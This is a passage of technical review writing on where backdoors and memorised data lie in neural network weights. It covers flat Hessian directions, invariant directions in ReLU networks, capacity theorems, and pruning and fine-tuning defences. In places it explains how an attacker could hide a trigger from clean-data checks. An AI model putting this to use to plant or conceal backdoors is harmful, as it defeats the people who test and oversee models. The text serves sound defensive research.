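Many other units are on for some images and off for the rest. Only the images that switch a unit on constrain its incoming weights, so those weights can change in any way that alters the unit's input only on the other images. In a ResNet-50, a large image classifier, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found a channel with 4,608 incoming weights that was active on only 992 patches across 10,000 images. Those patches impose at most 992 constraints, which leaves at least 3,616 independent directions in which the weights can change.

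### The size of the invariant regions

Their main experiments used ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 128 units each, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. They analysed each network on 10,000 of the training images. Each image has ten outputs, so there were 100,000 output values to preserve and only 67,210 parameters. Any freedom they found to change the parameters without changing these outputs therefore cannot be due to having too few images.

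Once the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, changes along 16 to 64 per cent of the parameter dimensions in the second and third hidden layers left the frozen outputs unchanged. Absent features alone accounted for 0 to 7 per cent, so looking only for weights like w₃ would miss most of these dimensions. The counts below are for one network's third hidden layer, which has 16,512 parameters.

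| Source of freedom | Epoch 50 | Epoch 59 | Epoch 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 768 | 768 | 6,400 |
| Changes that later layers ignore | 4,797 | 5,289 | 6,794 |
| Remainder, mostly from units inactive on some images | 2,762 | 2,879 | 2,137 |
| Total directions | 8,327 | 8,936 | 15,331 |
| Share of the layer's parameters | 50% | 54% | 93% |

At epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), six units in the second hidden layer were off for every image. Each has 128 outgoing weights, which gives the 768 absent-feature directions. By epoch 500, 48 units in the second layer and 86 in the third were off for every image, while test accuracy had risen only from 97.3 to 97.5 per cent. Most of the extra freedom to change parameters without changing clean outputs therefore came from units that turned off after the network had already learned the task.

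The invariant share varies greatly with the architecture. At epoch 500, the second hidden layer's share averaged 6.7 per cent in networks 32 units wide and 87.9 per cent in networks 256 units wide. At equal training accuracy, however, the share did not rise steadily with width. Increasing the depth from two to five hidden layers reduced the second layer's share from 79.9 per cent to zero. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, had much smaller invariant shares. These percentages therefore cannot be carried over to a language model, or even to another image classifier.

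A single-layer count also leaves out interactions between layers. A change in an early layer can alter the features that a later layer receives, so two changes that each leave clean outputs unchanged may alter them when combined. In MNIST networks 64 units wide, Lanzillotta and Hofmann could combine all the single-layer changes without altering clean outputs. In a network trained on only 1,000 images, they could combine only 6,719 or 7,999 of the 13,034 directions found by counting each layer separately, depending on the order in which they treated the layers.

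### How far the weights can move

Absent-feature changes preserve the real network's outputs at any distance, provided earlier layers stay fixed or change only in the same way. The other changes preserve them only up to a limited distance, because a large enough step switches some units on or off. Lanzillotta and Hofmann counted a change as visible when the root-mean-square difference in the outputs exceeded 0.001. In the 64-unit networks, the median distance before a visible change was about 300 times as long in the invariant directions as in generic ones.

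They also estimated how far the parameters could safely move in most directions. In every fully connected ReLU network they tested, they found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of invariant directions kept the outputs within the tolerance at all tested distances up to 0.316. The corresponding distance for generic directions was at least 100 times shorter. These figures come from random directions, but an attacker would choose a direction for its effect on triggered inputs, and that direction could be among the few unsafe ones.

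Many transformers use GELU, a smooth version of the rectified unit. Unlike the rectified unit, GELU is not exactly zero over any whole range of inputs. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no clear set of exactly invariant directions in their GELU networks, but they found a similarly large set along which the outputs changed only slightly. In the third hidden layer, the outputs stayed within the tolerance up to a distance of 1 along every sampled direction, but exceeded it along all of them by the time the distance reached 10. An attacker would therefore probably have to accept parameter changes that slightly alter the outputs on clean data.

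### How this freedom relates to the Hessian

These results also show when zero curvature means that the outputs are unchanged. Suppose a network has errors e on the dataset and a weight change alters its outputs by ΔF. With squared error as the loss, and averaging over the images, the loss changes by

ΔL = 2⟨e, ΔF⟩ + ‖ΔF‖²

If the network fits the data exactly, the error e is zero and the loss can stay the same only if every output does. If some error remains, the two terms can cancel, so the loss can stay the same even when outputs change.

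The MNIST networks used squared error and fitted their data almost exactly, so the directions with zero curvature should be nearly the same as those that leave outputs unchanged. Lanzillotta and Hofmann confirmed this in three 64-unit networks. They constructed an average of 4,088 invariant directions per network, equal to about 16 per cent of the number of parameters. These included almost every direction in which the Hessian's eigenvalue was zero to numerical precision.

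Directions with small but non-zero curvature were far more common. Those with eigenvalues below 0.0001 in absolute value accounted for 91 per cent of all directions in parameter space, and the outputs changed sooner along them. Nearly all directions are flat in this looser sense, but far fewer leave the outputs on clean data unchanged.

### Freedom that a trigger can use

Some invisible changes, like the rescaling directions described earlier, leave the output unchanged for every input and so cannot store a backdoor. For example, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found 6,190 exactly invariant directions in the last layers of a vision transformer. All of them arise from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of values and rescales the result. Adding the same number to every value before this step therefore doesn't change its result, whatever the input.

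Their tests on new inputs suggest that much of the freedom in the MNIST networks is also of this kind. They took networks at epoch 500, added 10,000 new inputs to the original set of images, and measured what percentage of the invariant directions in the hidden layers remained. When the new inputs were more digits, 93.8 to 99.0 per cent remained. With photographs of house numbers, 96.7 to 99.4 per cent did. With random noise, the average was 99.9 per cent in the second hidden layer and 98.9 per cent in the third.

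The small losses still matter because a backdoor may need only one suitable direction. The third hidden layer had about 15,000 invariant directions at epoch 500, so a loss of 1.1 per cent means that roughly 165 directions changed the outputs on noise but not on the original images. An attacker can choose a trigger for this purpose, whereas the noise was not designed for it. However, the new digits generally exposed more such directions than the noise did, so some of the apparent room for hidden behaviour is just behaviour on ordinary images outside the sample.

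The test also misses some backdoors that require a large weight change. Suppose a unit receives a total input of −5 on every image, so it is always off, and the trigger changes a feature from 0, its value on all clean images, to 1. A small increase in the unit's weight on that feature has no effect even on triggered images, so the test counts the change as harmless. But increasing the weight by 8 raises the total input on triggered images to 3, which switches the unit on, while the input on clean images stays at −5. The unit can then pass a signal to later layers only when the trigger is present.

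### Excess capacity and the existence of backdoors

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask a similar question about the functions a learner can represent, without reference to weights or curvature. Suppose a classifier h* labels every input correctly, and the learner chooses from a class of classifiers H that includes h*. They define the memorisation capacity of H on top of h* as the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs with this property: for every way of assigning one of two labels to each set, some classifier in H gives those labels and still agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1.

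Ordinary data must fall into such sets with probability zero, because otherwise changing the sets' labels would cause errors on that data. For backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that a permitted trigger can produce from inputs of the class under attack. A permitted trigger must not change the true label of ordinary inputs. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign.

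They then prove two results about an attacker who adds mislabelled, triggered examples to the training set:

- If the memorisation capacity is at least 1, a successful backdoor attack exists.
- If it is 0, no attack can meet their conditions for success.

A learner under attack must be able to find a classifier that makes no errors on either the clean or the poisoned training examples. The attack succeeds if, with high probability, that classifier gives the attacker's label to nearly all triggered inputs. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the number of clean ones, so poisoned examples can make up a tiny fraction of a large training set.

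If a linear classifier's inputs have d coordinates but clean data occupy only s dimensions, its capacity is at least d − s. In the three-coordinate example, d is 3 and s is 2, so the capacity is at least one backdoor. In the proof, the unused coordinate has enough weight that the trigger contributes twice the largest clean score. If that score is 3, as for the stop sign above, a contribution of −6 is enough to reverse any answer. When d is large enough compared with s, a random trigger also works with high probability, even if the attacker does not know which dimensions the clean data occupy.

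In this linear case, the number of invisible weight directions is also d − s. The two counts can differ greatly in a deep network, where a unit that no input could switch on may add hundreds of invisible directions but no capacity to recognise a trigger. Manoj and Blum's guarantee also relies on the VC dimension, a measure of how many labelings a class of classifiers can fit. They note that arguments of this type do not explain why deep networks generalise.

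A learner can have room for a backdoor even without an absent feature. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes once, at 0.5. If the learner may use classifiers whose label changes up to five times, it has four changes left over. Changing the label at a single point and back takes two, so the learner can memorise two exceptional points. Randomly drawn test inputs would almost certainly miss both.

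Limiting the size of the weights can leave no room for a backdoor. Suppose a linear classifier must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. A trigger η then has to move some inputs from −1 or below to at least 1, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/‖η‖. For a trigger of length 0.5, that means a length of at least 4. If the learner limits the weight vector to the length that the clean data require, and the trigger is no longer than the gap between the clean data and the decision boundary, no classifier within that limit can fit enough of the poisoned examples. This failure to fit the training set reveals the attack.

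### Room without a backdoor, and a backdoor without room

Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that cause no errors on clean data. Spare capacity makes such backdoors possible, but a backdoor that causes a few errors may not need it. Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers have zero capacity when, for instance, the clean data fill a convex region with no gaps, because any change to the boundary then misclassifies some clean inputs. The Gaussian data in Seddik and Seddik's model also extend in every direction, yet poisoning planted a working backdoor there with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires perfect agreement on clean data and assumes that the correct classifier makes no mistakes. That assumption fails for Gaussian classes because they overlap.

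Training does not necessarily store a backdoor only in weights that leave clean outputs unchanged. In the three-coordinate example, the gradient from the poisoned input (2, 1, 1) is proportional to the input, so one training step changes the three weights in the ratio 2:1:1. Only a sixth of the squared change is in the third weight, the one that does not affect clean outputs. Clean examples push the other two weights back, and with enough training the third weight holds the backdoor, consistent with the H⁻¹g prediction. If training stops early, the backdoor remains partly in weights that affect clean outputs.

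Ordinary training cannot directly make some of the parameter changes that leave clean outputs unchanged. If a rectified unit is off for every training example, clean or poisoned, its incoming weights receive no gradient, so training on poisoned data cannot adjust them unless changes elsewhere in the network first switch the unit on. Someone who edits the weights directly could still change them. Lanzillotta and Hofmann did not study backdoors, so their counts show how much a clean network can change without detection on a given dataset, but not whether backdoors rely on such changes. Testing that requires evidence from attacked networks, including those in which researchers have found neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs.

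## Where backdoors and memorised data fall in the curvature spectrum

Researchers can locate a backdoor directly in the curvature spectrum only if the network is small enough for them to compute its whole Hessian. Keenan and colleagues used the 12,500-parameter network mentioned earlier, which classifies MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. They trained it on clean digits for 60 epochs, then for another 100 epochs on data in which 2 per cent of the images carried a trigger and the label 0. The trigger was a pattern of random noise blended into the image at 20 per cent opacity. Over five runs, clean accuracy averaged 93.5 per cent and the attack success rate averaged 97.6 per cent.

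The backdoor in these networks lay more in flat directions than ordinary behaviour did, but much of it lay outside the flattest ones. Some of the evidence also lacks a control that could change how it is interpreted. For larger models, the closest evidence is about memorised training data, which resembles a backdoor only in some respects.

### Gradients and weight differences

Keenan and colleagues computed the Hessian on clean digits and ranked its eigenvectors from sharpest to flattest. For each input, they took the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and measured the share of its squared length, or energy, along each eigenvector. The table gives the number of eigenvectors, counting from the sharpest, needed to reach 90 per cent of the total energy in each case. The last row gives the number expected for a random direction, which spreads its energy evenly.

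| Quantity | Eigenvectors for 90% | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of eigenvalues | 127 | 1% |
| Energy of clean gradients | 208 | 1.7% |
| Energy of backdoor gradients | 1,605 | 13% |
| Energy of a random direction | about 11,250 | 90% |

Keenan and colleagues also subtracted the clean network's weights from the backdoored network's and projected the difference onto the same eigenvectors. Going from the sharpest directions to the flattest, the energy of the difference accumulated slowly, even more slowly than that of the clean weights. They conclude that the backdoor mechanism lies in flat directions.

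The gradient shows which small changes to the finished network would most affect its response to a triggered input, while the weight difference shows which changes the second stage of training made. As in the earlier three-direction example, a network could have a very flat weight difference and fairly sharp backdoor gradients. The reverse is also possible if later training has changed the curvature.

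Gradient energy also doesn't measure how strongly the network responds. Keenan and colleagues divide each gradient by its length, so a triggered image with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a large one. This works for comparing directions, but it doesn't show how much a given weight change would damage the backdoor.

### How flat the backdoor gradients are

Capturing 90 per cent of the backdoor gradients' energy takes nearly eight times as many eigenvectors as for clean gradients, but only about a seventh as many as for a random direction. The flattest 10,900 or so directions make up 87 per cent of the total but hold only 10 per cent of the backdoor gradients' energy, whereas a random direction would have about 87 per cent of its energy there.

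Whether these directions count as "flat" depends on the cut-off. The first 127 eigenvectors account for 90 per cent of the eigenvalue total, so the next 1,478 account for at most 10 per cent, if we ignore any negative eigenvalues. Their average curvature is then at most about a hundredth of the average among the first 127. They would count as flat with a cut-off at 127, although thousands of directions are flatter. Small networks can also lack a natural boundary, as language models do. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) found that the eigenvalues of a recurrent network with 4,611 parameters fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude.

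The low count for clean gradients is less informative than it looks, because they lean towards sharp directions almost by construction. If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, its loss is −log p, and differentiating twice gives

∇²(−log p) = ggᵀ − ∇²p / p,

where g is the gradient of the loss. Averaged over the clean data, the left side is the Hessian and ggᵀ becomes the second moment of the clean gradients. If the last term is small, the curvature along any direction is simply the average squared gradient in that direction. Clean gradients must then be large where the clean loss is sharp.

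If the last term were zero, the average squared gradient would reach 90 per cent of its total at exactly 127 eigenvectors. The measured number was 208, which is not far off given that Keenan and colleagues rescaled every gradient and took their clean examples only from the digit 0. The identity is still a rough guide, though. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) found that the last term stayed significant in a small network even after training had converged.

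No such identity ties triggered inputs to the clean Hessian, because the clean data do not include them. The same is true of other unfamiliar inputs. If someone computed the Hessian without any sevens, the gradients for sevens would probably look flatter too. So the figure of 1,605 needs to be compared with the same measurement on unusual images without a backdoor trigger.

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) used gradients in flat directions to detect unfamiliar inputs in networks that had not been attacked. The method removes the components of an input's gradient that lie in the sharpest directions and scores the input by the length of what remains. A high score means that changing the weights in ways the training data barely constrain could alter the prediction for that input.

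In one test, Madras and colleagues trained a face classifier on photographs in which the label "male" always coincided with eyeglasses, then looked for faces that broke the pattern. The score ranked a pattern-breaking face above an ordinary one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the label was "attractive" instead of "male", the figure was only 45 per cent. They measured the length of the flat component rather than its share of the whole gradient, so their scores cannot be converted into eigenvector counts. But the results do show that a large gradient in flat directions need not come from a backdoor.

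The small-network test does not measure the clean network's gradients on digits with the trigger pattern, or the backdoored network's gradients on digits with a different noise pattern. These comparisons would help to separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the images being unusual. The test's trigger also favours the flat-direction argument, because its noise covers the whole image, including the edges, which are almost always black in MNIST, like the blank corner pixel described earlier. A trigger made from ordinary pen strokes might give a lower count.

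Keenan and colleagues also checked whether pairs of gradients pointed the same way along each eigenvector. Two clean gradients usually agreed, especially in sharp directions, while clean and backdoor gradients agreed less often. Together with the energy figures, these results narrowly met the condition under which their detector should work.

### The missing control for the weight difference

The weight difference looks flat beside the clean weights, but weight decay had already shaped those weights. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Suppose that, without decay, training would settle at w₀ along an eigenvector with curvature λ. With decay of strength α, it settles where the two pulls balance:

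λ(w − w₀) + αw = 0, so w = w₀ λ / (λ + α).

Keenan and colleagues used α = 0.01 in the clean stage. A component with curvature 1 then keeps 99 per cent of its value, while one with curvature 0.0001 keeps about 1 per cent. Where there is no curvature, only weight decay changes the component. With their learning rate and momentum, it would shrink the component to roughly 0.25 per cent of its starting value over about 1,200 training steps, if the learning rate stayed constant. Training therefore leaves the clean weights with little energy in flat directions, and almost any other vector would look flat by comparison.

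Another problem is that the second stage had no weight decay. Without that pull towards zero, the weights drift back towards w₀ even if every training image is clean. In the quadratic approximation, 100 epochs at the second stage's learning rate would increase a component with curvature 1 by about 1 per cent, and one with curvature 0.01 by about 86 per cent. Removing weight decay could therefore cause some of the movement in flat directions that Keenan and colleagues attribute to the backdoor.

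A fairer control would be to continue training the clean network for another 100 epochs with the same settings and no poisoned images, then project the resulting weight difference onto the same eigenvectors. If it accumulated energy just as slowly, the flatness of the backdoor's weight difference would be weak evidence of anything specific to backdoors. Keenan and colleagues do not report such a run.

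Research on ordinary training gives some reason to expect that a backdoor would also look flat. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that training gradients soon settle into a few of the sharpest directions, about as many as there are classes, and suggested that learning may happen there. But when *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* confined each update to those directions, the training loss stopped falling.

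Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, reproduced both findings in a small network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits. Its gradients aligned increasingly with the ten sharpest directions. Training stalled when they kept only the part of each update along those directions, and continued almost as before when they removed that part. So a network can learn ordinary digits by moving along comparatively flat directions.

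"Flat" here broadly means everything outside the ten sharpest directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) defines the bulk differently, as the directions in which a change to the starting weights remains about the same size after training. Training confined to this bulk made no progress unless it had about 4,000 dimensions to work with, whereas about 300 were enough in the most favourable region outside it. Ordinary learning may therefore depend on directions that are flatter than the top ten but that training still constrains. The gradient figures are compatible with backdoors also depending on such directions.

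All five runs used the same small architecture, dataset and attack, so the small variation between them is not evidence about other settings. Keenan and colleagues call for tests at a larger scale.

### Approximating curvature in large models

To find the flat directions of a language model, researchers usually turn to Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). It treats each weight matrix separately. Let a be the vector of activations entering the matrix, and g the gradient of the loss at its output. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then gᵢaⱼ. A direction in the space of these weights can pair a pattern u on the output side with a pattern v on the input side, and its curvature is approximately the average over the data of

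(uᵀg)² (vᵀa)².

K-FAC replaces this average of a product with the product of the two averages, so it needs only two small matrices, the averages of ggᵀ and aaᵀ. If their eigenvalues are λᵢ and μⱼ, the curvature for the corresponding pair of eigenvectors is λᵢμⱼ. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the exact curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have a million each.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the drawbacks of this shortcut. K-FAC ignores interactions between different weight matrices, although Granziol and Juarev found that layers are strongly coupled. It also assumes that activations and gradients are independent, which they are not. Suppose half the inputs have a squared activation of 4 and a squared gradient of 0, and the other half have the reverse. The product is zero on every input, so the direction is flat. K-FAC instead multiplies the two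 averages, 2 and 2, and estimates the curvature as 4.

Some evidence suggests that the K-FAC approximation is good enough for practical use. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) taught a digit classifier to recognise clothing while restricting the weight changes to flat directions of the digit loss. The network was small enough that they could compute these directions both exactly and with K-FAC. The exact directions preserved digit recognition best, and the K-FAC directions did almost as well. This supports using K-FAC to find safe directions, but doesn't guarantee that it ranks the very flattest ones correctly.

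### Why memorised data looks flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to look for memorised text in OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Earlier work had associated memorisation with sharp curvature. Small changes to the weights a model uses to recite a memorised passage greatly increase the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues argue that the curvature for these weights is low when averaged over many examples, because each memorised passage depends on its own directions in weight space.

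Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples that all use a shared grammatical mechanism, with curvature 1 on each. One of the examples is a memorised passage, which also has curvature 100 along a direction that no other example uses. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature is 1 for the shared mechanism and 100/1,000 = 0.1 for the memorised direction. The memorised direction is therefore ten times flatter than the shared mechanism on average, even though it is a hundred times sharper on the passage itself.

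Measurements on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model fit this account, although the separation is only partial, since memorised passages and other text both activate directions across the whole spectrum. At the input to layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorised passages did.

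The separation also depends on how the model was trained. Merullo and colleagues trained several image classifiers with different amounts of weight decay and gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels, which the classifiers could learn only by memorising them. More weight decay generally separated memorised from ordinary images more sharply along the curvature spectrum. A backdoor might therefore appear in different parts of the spectrum in two models that differ only in weight decay.

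### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues next split each chosen weight matrix into its K-FAC components, kept the sharpest ones that together held 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the flatter ones to zero. In the seven-billion-parameter model, they edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages, recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
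| Historical quotations, recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The curvature edit needed examples of the text to be forgotten only to choose which layers to change. A method that instead used a set of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off cut exact recitation of other training passages to 6.0 per cent, but left it at 60.0 per cent for the quotations. The curvature edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8.

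These results do not prove that curvature itself is what matters. Merullo and colleagues also tried discarding the weakest components of the weight matrices, those with the smallest singular values, without using curvature data. This reduced exact recitation to 3.0 per cent for training passages and 17.5 per cent for quotations, with slightly better perplexity. The weak components and the flat components may largely be the same in this model.

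The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had memorised randomly labelled images. Both edits cut the share of these images that received their random label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. The classifier gave 66.5 per cent of them their true label after the curvature edit, and 58.9 per cent after the other edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent with the curvature edit, and to 67.8 per cent with the other edit.

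In the language model, the edit impaired much more than recitation. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a multi-step arithmetic test fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need directions that few other tasks use.

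Factual recall declined most for rarer kinds of fact. Accuracy barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent of its original level for companies' chief executives. Flat directions therefore support useful behaviour that isn't hidden, as well as recitation of memorised data. A behaviour's dependence on them is weak evidence that someone planted it.

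### Writing new behaviour into flat directions

Deleting flat components shows what is already stored in them, while Ikram and colleagues tested whether flat directions can also store new facts. They inserted thousands of facts into language models, including an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and projected every update onto directions in which the loss on general abilities is flat. The edits mostly succeeded, and general abilities fell by less than 1 per cent on average.

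In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a similar restriction to teach models mathematics and programming and to make them forget selected information. To decide which directions were flat, they measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved from those of the original model. This drift is never negative and is zero for the original model, so the original model always minimises it, even if training stopped before the ordinary loss reached a minimum. The drift's curvature at that point therefore has none of the negative eigenvalues that complicated the earlier formula.

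If κ is the largest K-FAC curvature among the permitted directions of a weight matrix, and the weight change ΔW has squared length ‖ΔW‖², the matrix adds at most

½ κ ‖ΔW‖²

to the drift, as long as the quadratic and K-FAC approximations hold. With κ = 0.001 and a squared length of 4, the limit is 0.002. A change ten times longer would raise it to 0.2, so flat directions offer no protection against very large changes.

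These experiments show that flat directions in real language models can hold specific new behaviour with little effect on the rest of what the model does. An inserted fact is in some ways closer to a backdoor than a memorised passage is, since someone has chosen a response for certain prompts and wants everything else to stay the same. But both methods force the updates into flat directions. Ordinary training on poisoned data does not, and Xiao and colleagues found that unrestricted fine-tuning damaged existing abilities more. The experiments therefore do not show that a backdoor would end up in flat directions without that restriction.

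### How far memorised data resembles a backdoor

A memorised passage and a backdoor both connect a narrow set of inputs to an output that one would not predict from the rest of the data. Few ordinary inputs constrain the weights involved, so the loss averaged over ordinary inputs should look flat with respect to those weights. This similarity is a good reason to treat the memorisation results as evidence about backdoors.

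However, all triggered inputs can share one direction, whereas each memorised passage uses its own directions. In the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, suppose that 20 carry a trigger and that each has curvature 100 along the same direction. That direction's average curvature over the whole training set is then 2, which makes it sharper than the shared grammatical mechanism. The same direction could have no curvature on clean data alone. A defender who kept only the sharpest components would then delete the backdoor if they measured curvature on clean data, but could preserve it if they used the poisoned training set.

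A backdoor also has to work on inputs the model has never seen. The noise trigger in the small network turns almost any digit into a 0, so the network must detect the trigger in many different images. It may reuse ordinary features to do so, and removing those features would damage clean performance. Reciting a fixed passage requires much less generalisation.

Merullo and colleagues did not test a backdoored model. They expect that some of the memorised text their edit suppresses could resurface after further training. Similarly, if a backdoor disappeared after the same edit, the remaining weights might still contain enough of it for later training to restore it.

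## Neurons, layers and weight differences as locations of a backdoor

Most researchers who search for a backdoor inside a network look for particular neurons or layers, or for a direction in the weights or internal signals, rather than computing a curvature spectrum. Some of their findings fit the claim that backdoors lie in flat directions, and neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs give a simple mechanism for it. But most of these methods measure how much a component matters to the backdoor or how much it changed when the backdoor was planted, and neither quantity determines how the clean loss curves.

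### Neurons that are dormant on clean inputs

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied backdoored networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The triggers were, respectively, a particular pair of sunglasses, a noise pattern and a Post-it note. They ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average output of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. A "neuron" here is a whole channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the layer's input.

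The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. Removing neurons that responded only to triggered inputs then lowered the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. Further removals reduced clean accuracy too. By the time it had dropped by about 4 per cent, the attack success rate had fallen from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs. The traffic-sign rate remained high partly because any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

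Removing neurons from a layer locates the backdoor only loosely, because the attack success rate did not drop sharply until 68 to 82 per cent of them were gone. Still, a backdoor can occupy flat directions of the clean loss by using dormant neurons, because small changes to an inactive neuron's weights do not affect that loss.

Liu and colleagues use the same fact to explain why fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place, because dormant neurons receive almost no gradient and their weights hardly change. Fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of the speech attack only from 77 to 43.5 per cent and that of the traffic-sign attack from 99.1 to 92.1 per cent. However, it eliminated the face attack, even though that network clearly had dormant neurons. Perhaps fine-tuning changed earlier layers, which clean inputs do use, so that the sunglasses no longer activated those neurons.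 Liu and colleagues also found that clean and backdoor behaviour can share the same neurons, so a backdoor does not require separate storage, although training often produces it.

### Neurons that can set off the backdoor

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that activate the backdoor when their weights change slightly. If a neuron has weights w and bias b and receives inputs x, its output after the change is

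σ((1 + δ)wᵀx + (1 + ξ)b),

where σ is the activation function and neither δ nor ξ may exceed a fixed limit in size. They chose δ and ξ for all the neurons together so as to raise the clean loss as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, backdoored networks then made more errors than a clean network with the same limit. Most of the misclassified images received the attacker's label, although none of them carried a trigger.

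Wu and Wang suggest that these changes switch on neurons that are normally dormant. Suppose that on clean images a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 3 and its bias is −3.5, so its total input is −0.5 and it is off. Increasing the weights by 5 per cent and shrinking the bias by 5 per cent raises the total to −0.175, so the neuron stays off. With changes of 40 per cent, the total is 4.2 − 2.1 = 2.1, and the neuron turns on for every clean image. The clean loss is exactly flat for changes below about 7.7 per cent and can rise steeply beyond that. The Hessian can therefore show the loss as flat in this neuron's direction even when the neuron is highly sensitive by Wu and Wang's measure.

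To remove the backdoor, they gave each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. Using 500 clean images, they adjusted the masks to keep the network accurate with and without the worst perturbation they could find, then deleted the neurons whose masks fell below 0.2. This typically removed about 5 per cent of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18. The attack success rate fell below 1 per cent for five of six attacks and to 3.98 per cent for the sixth, while clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average.

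But sensitivity does not always identify the neurons that carry the backdoor. In an attack that blended a trigger pattern into the whole image, deleting 233 neurons cut the success rate from 100 to 0.46 per cent. When Wu and Wang searched harder for the worst perturbation, with the same limit on its size, the method deleted 296 neurons but left the success rate at 31.34 per cent. They explain that large perturbations make many harmless neurons look sensitive as well.

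The number of neurons involved also depends on the layer. In a small network trained on MNIST digits, deleting two neurons in the second layer reduced the attack success rate to 0.43 per cent and left clean accuracy at 99.04 per cent. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left the attack success rate higher, at 4.42 per cent, and clean accuracy lower, at 92.48 per cent. The trigger's signal must pass through both layers, so the backdoor uses more than the two second-layer neurons, although deleting them is the easiest way to interrupt it.

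Recent measurements show that where a backdoor appears to be stored depends heavily on the attack and on the measure. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten attacks on image classifiers in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. Attacks using patches and blended patterns tended to concentrate the backdoor in identifiable channels. Attacks that leave the poisoned images' labels correct did so less, but some of them also succeeded less often, which may partly explain the difference.

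One of the ten attacks puts the backdoor in a single channel per layer, so its location is known in advance. It stood out when Tajalli and colleagues measured how strongly each channel can influence later layers, and when they measured how much each channel's output changes when the trigger appears. It stood out less when they multiplied the two measures, chose a different layer and combined the channels' scores differently. So even a backdoor confined to one channel per layer may not look concentrated by every reasonable measure.

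### Retraining one part of the network

An image classifier usually has a backbone of convolutional layers that extracts features and a final layer, the classifier proper, that turns them into a score for each label. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned different parts of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on a small set of clean images. The table gives the range of attack success rates over four attacks and the average clean accuracy.

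| Part fine-tuned | Attack success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.3% |
| Whole network | 3.8–4.9% | 86.1% |
| Backbone only | 4.0–5.1% | 85.6% |
| Final layer only, ordinary gradient descent | 93.6–98.3% | 90.6% |
| Final layer only, natural gradient | 0.4–2.6% | 88.7% |

The training method in the last row removed the backdoor by changing only the final layer, and it damaged clean accuracy less than retraining the backbone did. Without this result, one would probably conclude that the backdoor was in the backbone, because retraining the backbone removed it about as well as retraining everything, while retraining the final layer with ordinary gradient descent hardly affected it. Ordinary gradient descent failed because it had not found a suitable change to the final layer.

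Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient g, so it moves slowly along flat directions, where the loss has little slope. Natural gradient descent moves them in proportion to F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the clean Hessian. This lengthens the steps along flat directions. Karim and colleagues also added a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to clean data. Their success is therefore to be expected if the final layer's contribution to the backdoor lies in fairly flat directions. They did not test this explanation, and instead attribute the difference between the two methods' results to how well each escapes a sharp minimum.

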